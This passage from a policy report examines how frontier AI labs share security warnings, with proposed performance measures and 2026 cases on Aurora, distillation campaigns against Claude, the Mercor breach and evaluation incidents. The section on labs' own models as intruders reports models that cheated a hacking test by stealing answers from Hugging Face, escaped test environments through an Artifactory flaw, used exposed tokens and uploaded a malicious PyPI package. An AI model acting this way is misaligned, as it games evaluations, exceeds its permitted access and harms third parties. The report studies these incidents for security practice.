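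NIST advises organisations to state in their policies who may disconnect or shut down equipment. At a frontier lab, someone with that authority has to be reachable at night. DHS and DOJ stress that the 2015 Act does not permit "hacking back", so neither lab may break into the rented server to delete the stolen files.

The recipient should then check the suppliers it shares with the sender, starting with any that hold passwords to its systems. A supplier can compare events across all its customers and may see an attack before any of them does. Its contracts may limit what it can tell other customers, so labs should negotiate terms in advance that let it share information without naming the victim. The recipient should phone the supplier, since the intruder may be reading messages on the supplier's support system.

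The reply to the sender can be short. "We searched 18 months of network logs and found nothing" is useful. So is "We only have 90 days of logs", which shows that the answer is less certain. If the recipient finds a match, it should send any new addresses or fingerprints, after removing its own sensitive details as the sender did. In one of Johnson and colleagues' scenarios, a company with strong malware analysis examines another company's sample and shares its findings with the whole group. A lab that rarely detects intruders first could contribute in this way.

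The 2015 Act doesn't require a lab to act on a warning it receives, so the sender can't rely on the law to get a reply. The labs can agree beforehand to answer within a set time, such as four hours.

The recipient should keep the warning within the security team, in an encrypted store that records who opens it. NIST lists many other people who may have a role in responding to an attack, including senior managers, lawyers, human resources and the press office. Most can help without reading the warning. The chief executive may need to know that the lab is searching for an intruder after a credible tip, but doesn't need to know which competitor sent it.

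### How warnings fail

Recipients can often recognize a false alarm when several of them find matches that all lead to the same innocent explanation, such as a manufacturer's maintenance tool. If five labs each spend six hours searching, a mistaken warning wastes 30 hours of work, a small loss compared with losing a frontier model. Repeated false alarms do more harm, because a tired analyst may leave the next warning until morning. A quick retraction that explains the mistake can limit this harm.

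Warnings can also be too vague to use. "We have seen sophisticated activity against AI infrastructure and encourage vigilance" gives a security team nothing to search for. The usual signs of a vague warning are that recipients send a string of questions, or thank the sender politely and don't search. Sometimes the sender knows very little, but perhaps more often somebody removed the useful details during a review. If the final version contains no address, fingerprint or recognisable behaviour, the sender should compare it with the internal note and restore a useful detail.

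If the notice leaks to the intruder, several labs may see a sudden change. For example, the rented server may go silent an hour after the notice, or the program may delete itself from machines that nobody has touched. The sender's own investigation could also have alerted the intruder, so such a change doesn't prove a leak. Investigators can compare the time of the change with the times of the notice and their own actions on the server.

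An insider at the receiving lab would cause a similar change, but possibly at that lab alone. The lab's logs might disappear just before the search, or the intruder might stop using an account that only that lab had begun to watch. Investigators can check everyone who opened the warning if only six people did, but the access record is almost useless if someone forwarded the warning to a mailing list of 400. Two people from different teams should run the search separately, so that one dishonest analyst can't hide the evidence.

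Commercial use is harder to spot. A customer might ask about a break-in that the sender never made public, or a rival's sales staff might start talking about the sender's security. DHS and DOJ give a similar example, in which a company tells others about a competitor's breach to sell its own product. They conclude that this is not sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, so the Act does not protect it. It would be safer to keep sending that rival the bare indicators, even though the sender may want to stop warning it, because a theft from the rival could harm others too.

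Delay is the easiest failure to measure, as long as the lab records when its security team confirmed the indicators and when someone approved the notice. If approval takes three days, an intruder at a peer lab gets another 15 gigabytes by copying five a night, or 600 by copying 200 a night.

Johnson and colleagues accept legal restrictions that address real business, legal or privacy concerns, but warn that arbitrary ones make shared information less useful and less timely. NIST suggests that legal experts review response plans and procedures. If these experts approve a standard form in advance, with fixed fields for addresses, fingerprints, dates and suspicious behaviour, the security team needs to consult them only about information that doesn't fit the form.

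Investigators may have better reasons to ask for a delay, since a warning could disrupt their work or alert a suspect. The lab should ask them which detail would cause the harm and how long they need it withheld. It may be able to send the fingerprint now and the address tomorrow. An open-ended request to wait is much harder to justify while attackers may be stealing a peer's weights.

### How an outsider could judge an arrangement

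Many of these failures are invisible from outside, but a few numbers would show whether an arrangement works. NIST notes that most incident response policies already include performance measures. A group of labs could agree on common ones:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from detection to notice | Time from the first genuine alert to the first notice, with the median and the slowest case | Intrusions that a lab never shared |
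| Warnings that lead to a search | Searches divided by the number of warnings delivered | Careless searches |
| Replies received | Replies within the agreed time divided by the number of warnings delivered | Replies that contain no findings |
| Contributions per member | Warnings and follow-up findings that each member sends in a year | Whether a quiet member had no intruders, failed to notice them or kept them secret |
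| Audits of use | Number of independent checks and of violations found | Misuse that left no record |

Averages can be misleading. If five notices take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 96 hours, the mean is 22 hours and the median is 4. The median shows that the channel is usually quick, but the 96-hour case most needs explaining.

Suppose six members send a total of 12 warnings in a year, and each warning goes to the other five members. If 45 of these 60 deliveries lead to a search, the overall rate is 75%. That rate could seem acceptable even if one member sent no warnings, received all 12 and searched after none of them, accounting for 12 of the 15 missed searches. An auditor should therefore see the figures for each member, even if the public sees only the totals.

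The auditor should also compare the warnings with each lab's internal incident records. Otherwise, a group could look fast by sharing the easy cases and hiding the embarrassing ones. A low number of warnings may just mean that there were few serious intrusions.

As of early December 2026, no AI body appears to publish any of these five measures. The Frontier Model Forum called its first-year results "promising" and said it hoped to share more lessons, but it gave no figures. SAFE's draft principles, as Muncaster reported them, do not include performance measures. The Forum might find it easiest to start with an audit of use, because an auditor could compare what its members did with the list of permitted uses it has already published.

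## What happened when AI companies shared warnings, and when they did not

No AI body publishes figures on how well warnings between developers work, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The public cases involve stolen corporate secrets, distillation, AI models that broke out of tests and a hacked supplier. The oldest of these cases is the most similar to a theft of weights.

### Google and the Aurora intrusions

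In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that attackers based in China had got into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Security researchers later named the campaign Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) made the theft public on 12 January, about four weeks after the discovery. It said the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals, and that Google was still notifying them.

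The announcement did not say what the attackers had taken. That April, The New York Times reported that the stolen material included software behind Google's password system, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation. Google could not get the copy back, and the same would be true for a developer whose model weights were stolen.

Google knew that one attacker was targeting both it and other companies, which those companies may not have known. It did not explain how it found out. A victim normally sees only its own logs, so a lab that catches an intruder may not know, as Google did, who else was targeted, and would have to guess which peers to warn.

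The recipients' options depended on what Google told them privately, which is not public. The announcement gave them no signs of the attack to search for, only general advice such as installing security updates and running antivirus software. Google published it before it had finished calling the other targets, so the attackers could learn that they had been detected before some of those targets heard anything.

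Aurora is a good precedent for the type of theft but a weaker one for sharing between rivals, because Google gained nothing from a break-in at a chemical company and so had little commercial reason to keep quiet. Google also had an unusual reason to speak. It believed a main aim of the attack was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and it used the announcement to say it would stop censoring its search results in China. Still, Google admitted a serious theft and warned other companies more than five years before the 2015 Act exempted such warnings from antitrust law.

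### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best-documented exchange of warnings between AI rivals concerns distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude.

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited |
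|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

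Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A warning is most useful then, because another lab can still block any of the campaign's traffic to its own models.

These campaigns are hard for one company to see in full. The sixteen million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, so each account averaged fewer than 700 and could pass for a busy customer. The distillers bought access from resellers who sell several companies' models and who spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller could open another, so a list of banned accounts is less useful to a peer lab than what the accounts have in common, such as a payment method or a repeated form of prompt.

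Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Industry partners also confirmed some of its findings from their own platforms. This confirmation is the clearest public example of one AI company's evidence strengthening another's.

However, the accusations are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the accounts or addresses behind them. Anthropic also had a political interest in the subject, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for them.

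In a February memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using increasingly sophisticated methods to try to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. A memo to lawmakers is of little use to a rival's security team, but this one showed that two competitors suspected the same company. Google also reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' capabilities.

By April the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum. They wanted to detect and stop attempts to copy their models and identify who was responsible, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report published in Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the exchange said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust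 guidance allowed them to share. This fits what the Forum's director told Congress in June.

There is little sign that the exchange ended the campaigns. Just Security noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, later said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to develop its own Kimi K3. If he is right, Moonshot distilled a newer model after Anthropic had publicly accused it in February. In September, US security agencies were still describing distillation by China-based companies as systematic (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The sharing may still have made distillation slower or more expensive, but nobody has published evidence either way.

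Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which shared account data may not catch. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, observed that labs may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that these purchases are harder to stop. The buyer needs no account with any lab, and the people who held the conversations may be ordinary customers.

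### Why labs share query logs more readily than evidence of a breach

A lab that shares evidence from its query logs, the records of what customers asked a model and when, can present itself as the victim of a competitor's dishonesty, since its own systems worked as they were built to. To report a break-in, however, a lab has to admit that its defences failed.

Logs also reveal less about the lab than evidence of a breach does. A payment method or a suspicious address doesn't reveal where the lab stores its weights or how its staff log in. Evidence of a breach comes from inside the network, so the lab has to edit it more carefully before sharing it.

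Labs also have less need to keep their detection of distillation secret, because a distiller expects to lose accounts and, unlike an intruder, gains little by learning that a lab has noticed it. Warnings stay useful for longer, too. A distiller collects its data over many thousands of exchanges, so a peer lab that hears a week late can still block the rest.

Every frontier developer that sells access to its models keeps similar logs, so a company that receives a warning knows where to look. The companies also share a commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation. US officials have estimated that it costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. It benefits foreign competitors of all three labs, so none of the three gains much when another's models are distilled.

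Query logs contain customers' words, which may include personal or confidential information, and a lab that wrongly flags an innocent customer could cause that customer to lose access to several services. Sharing hashes of prompts instead of their text reduces the privacy problem, but it still carries more legal risk than sharing an intruder's IP address.

Yet distillation is the subject on which the labs have acknowledged sharing information. If legal fear were the main obstacle, they should find it easier to share news of intruders. Embarrassment and competition are probably at least as important as legal fear. The labs may also share more about intruders than they have acknowledged, since a lab that privately warned a rival would have no reason to announce it.

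### The labs' own models as intruders

In the summer of 2026 several labs discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into simulated machines and find a hidden piece of information, but these models reached real machines. The incidents show how quickly, and by what route, news of a security problem passes between rivals, although no one was stealing weights.

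| Incident | When it happened | How the lab learned of it | When the lab disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Its own investigation, after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models in tests with Irregular | From April | Its own review, which began on 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models in tests with Irregular | Not disclosed | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
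| OpenAI's model in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | An evaluation that began on 25 July | The institute told it on 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta's model in tests with Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |

Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by an AI agent, then publicly disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose agent was responsible. OpenAI (2026) later announced that the intruder was its own models. The models had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability by stealing the answers from Hugging Face's database.

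OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered it only after the intrusion was over and the FBI had been informed. OpenAI's information came too late to help Hugging Face stop the attack, but it helped with the investigation. The agents had also entered four accounts on other services, and the owners had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

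The models escaped from a test environment with no direct internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages for use inside a company. This was directly relevant to other labs because a thief could use a flaw like that to carry weights out of an isolated network. On 21 July OpenAI said only that it had reported a flaw in third-party software to the vendor, and it named Artifactory a week later.

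OpenAI had good reason to wait before naming the program, because doing so could have helped attackers before a patch was ready. But another lab relying on the public statements could not have known during that week which of its servers to check. In its public account, OpenAI mentions notifying the vendor, Hugging Face and other service owners, but not rival labs. OpenAI could have warned those labs' security teams in confidence, and may have done so.

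Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 past test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic began the search two days after the disclosure and suspended its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found that its models had broken into three organisations across three incidents.

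The earliest hack dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen said in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson).

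This is the best public evidence that one lab's report of a problem can lead a competitor to find a problem of its own. Anthropic found its problem even though OpenAI gave no list of indicators and Anthropic's models had got out differently, through an internet connection that should have been closed. An intruder trying to steal weights would be harder to find this way, because Anthropic had complete transcripts of what its models did, while a human intruder leaves only the traces that a company happens to record.

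### The contractor they shared

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several frontier labs. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model attacked.

Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case the next day. Irregular later said the cases shared the same underlying issue.

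No lab has publicly said that it privately warned another. Anthropic publicly encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews on 30 July, a day after OpenAI had heard from Irregular. The news therefore seems to have passed from Anthropic to OpenAI through Irregular, the contractor. OpenAI said Irregular had also told it about related incidents at other labs.

Going through the contractor made sense because Irregular knew which labs had used the environment, could switch it off for all of them and could search logs that Anthropic couldn't see. The main weakness was the delay from Friday to Monday. If another lab had run the same test in that time, its model might have attacked the same website, though there is no public evidence that this happened. A three-day delay could matter much more if weights had been stolen.

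Labs that share a supplier also depend on its willingness to disclose incidents. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular declined to say whether its other clients had the same problem. A week later, Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which it had timed to follow its customers' statements. It still did not say how many incidents there had been, as The Record pointed out.

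Irregular may have told every affected client privately. It works for competing labs and has to protect their secrets, but confidentiality shouldn't stop it from sending each of them a technical warning that names no one. Irregular called for clearer ways to share information between organisations and said they should agree in advance how to exchange sensitive evidence such as model transcripts.

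Like Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models from more than one lab. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. They later identified 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the OpenAI model had used a login token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another lab's agent had left exposed. Neither lab could easily have worked this out from its own records. The institute told OpenAI six days after containing the activity, a delay that was reasonable only because the danger had passed.

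In one of these incidents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic gave the registry's security team the relevant indicators, much as a lab would give them to a peer after an attack on its weights. The registry's own systems had already removed the package, after about an hour.

Second, the disclosures came close together once OpenAI had made the first. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company that made such mistakes might face lawsuits and regulatory action. That is a strong reason to keep quiet. Disclosing second was less embarrassing, and Anthropic could even present its review as a responsible reaction to OpenAI's news. A lab that has lost weights may also find it easier to speak once a competitor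 has admitted to an intrusion, but this doesn't help the first lab to disclose.

### Mercor and the poisoned library

The clearest 2026 case of an outside attacker reaching a supplier to several labs is the Mercor breach. In March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

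Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models, confirmed on 2 April that it had been breached. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor later notified people whose data had been exposed that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded data. It described its detection as quick, but six days is enough time to copy a large amount of data.

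The attackers reportedly took four terabytes, including database records and source code. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) added that a leak site had published what was allegedly some of the data, including information from Mercor's Slack and videos of contractors talking to its AI systems. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* relayed unconfirmed reports that the breach may also have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. None of these accounts mentions model weights, which a company that supplies training data would not normally need, and the breach was a greater danger to the labs' know-how.

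Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, while OpenAI kept its projects going and checked whether its proprietary data had been exposed, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*, which drew on Wired's reporting. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also investigating. Each lab appears to have decided independently, which is safer under antitrust law.

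There is no public record of what the three companies told one another. A private warning about the library could hardly have added much, because LiteLLM had publicly disclosed the malware in late March. The malicious releases were versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so any company could search its machines for them within minutes.

The companies could have helped each other more with any attacks that followed the breach. If Meta had found that the intruder tried to use a Mercor contractor's login to enter Meta's network, Anthropic and OpenAI would have wanted to know at once, because the intruder might have had similar logins for their networks. There is no public evidence that anyone tried this, but a breach at a data supplier could lead to an attempt to steal weights in this way.

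The published files were more awkward to handle, because a lab searching them for its own data might find a competitor's training methods. An employee who kept reading could bring the lab the sort of competitively sensitive information that lawyers worry about. The lab would do better to stop and have its security team send the rival a short message saying where the file is. The rival could then work out which of its projects, passwords and people the leak had exposed.
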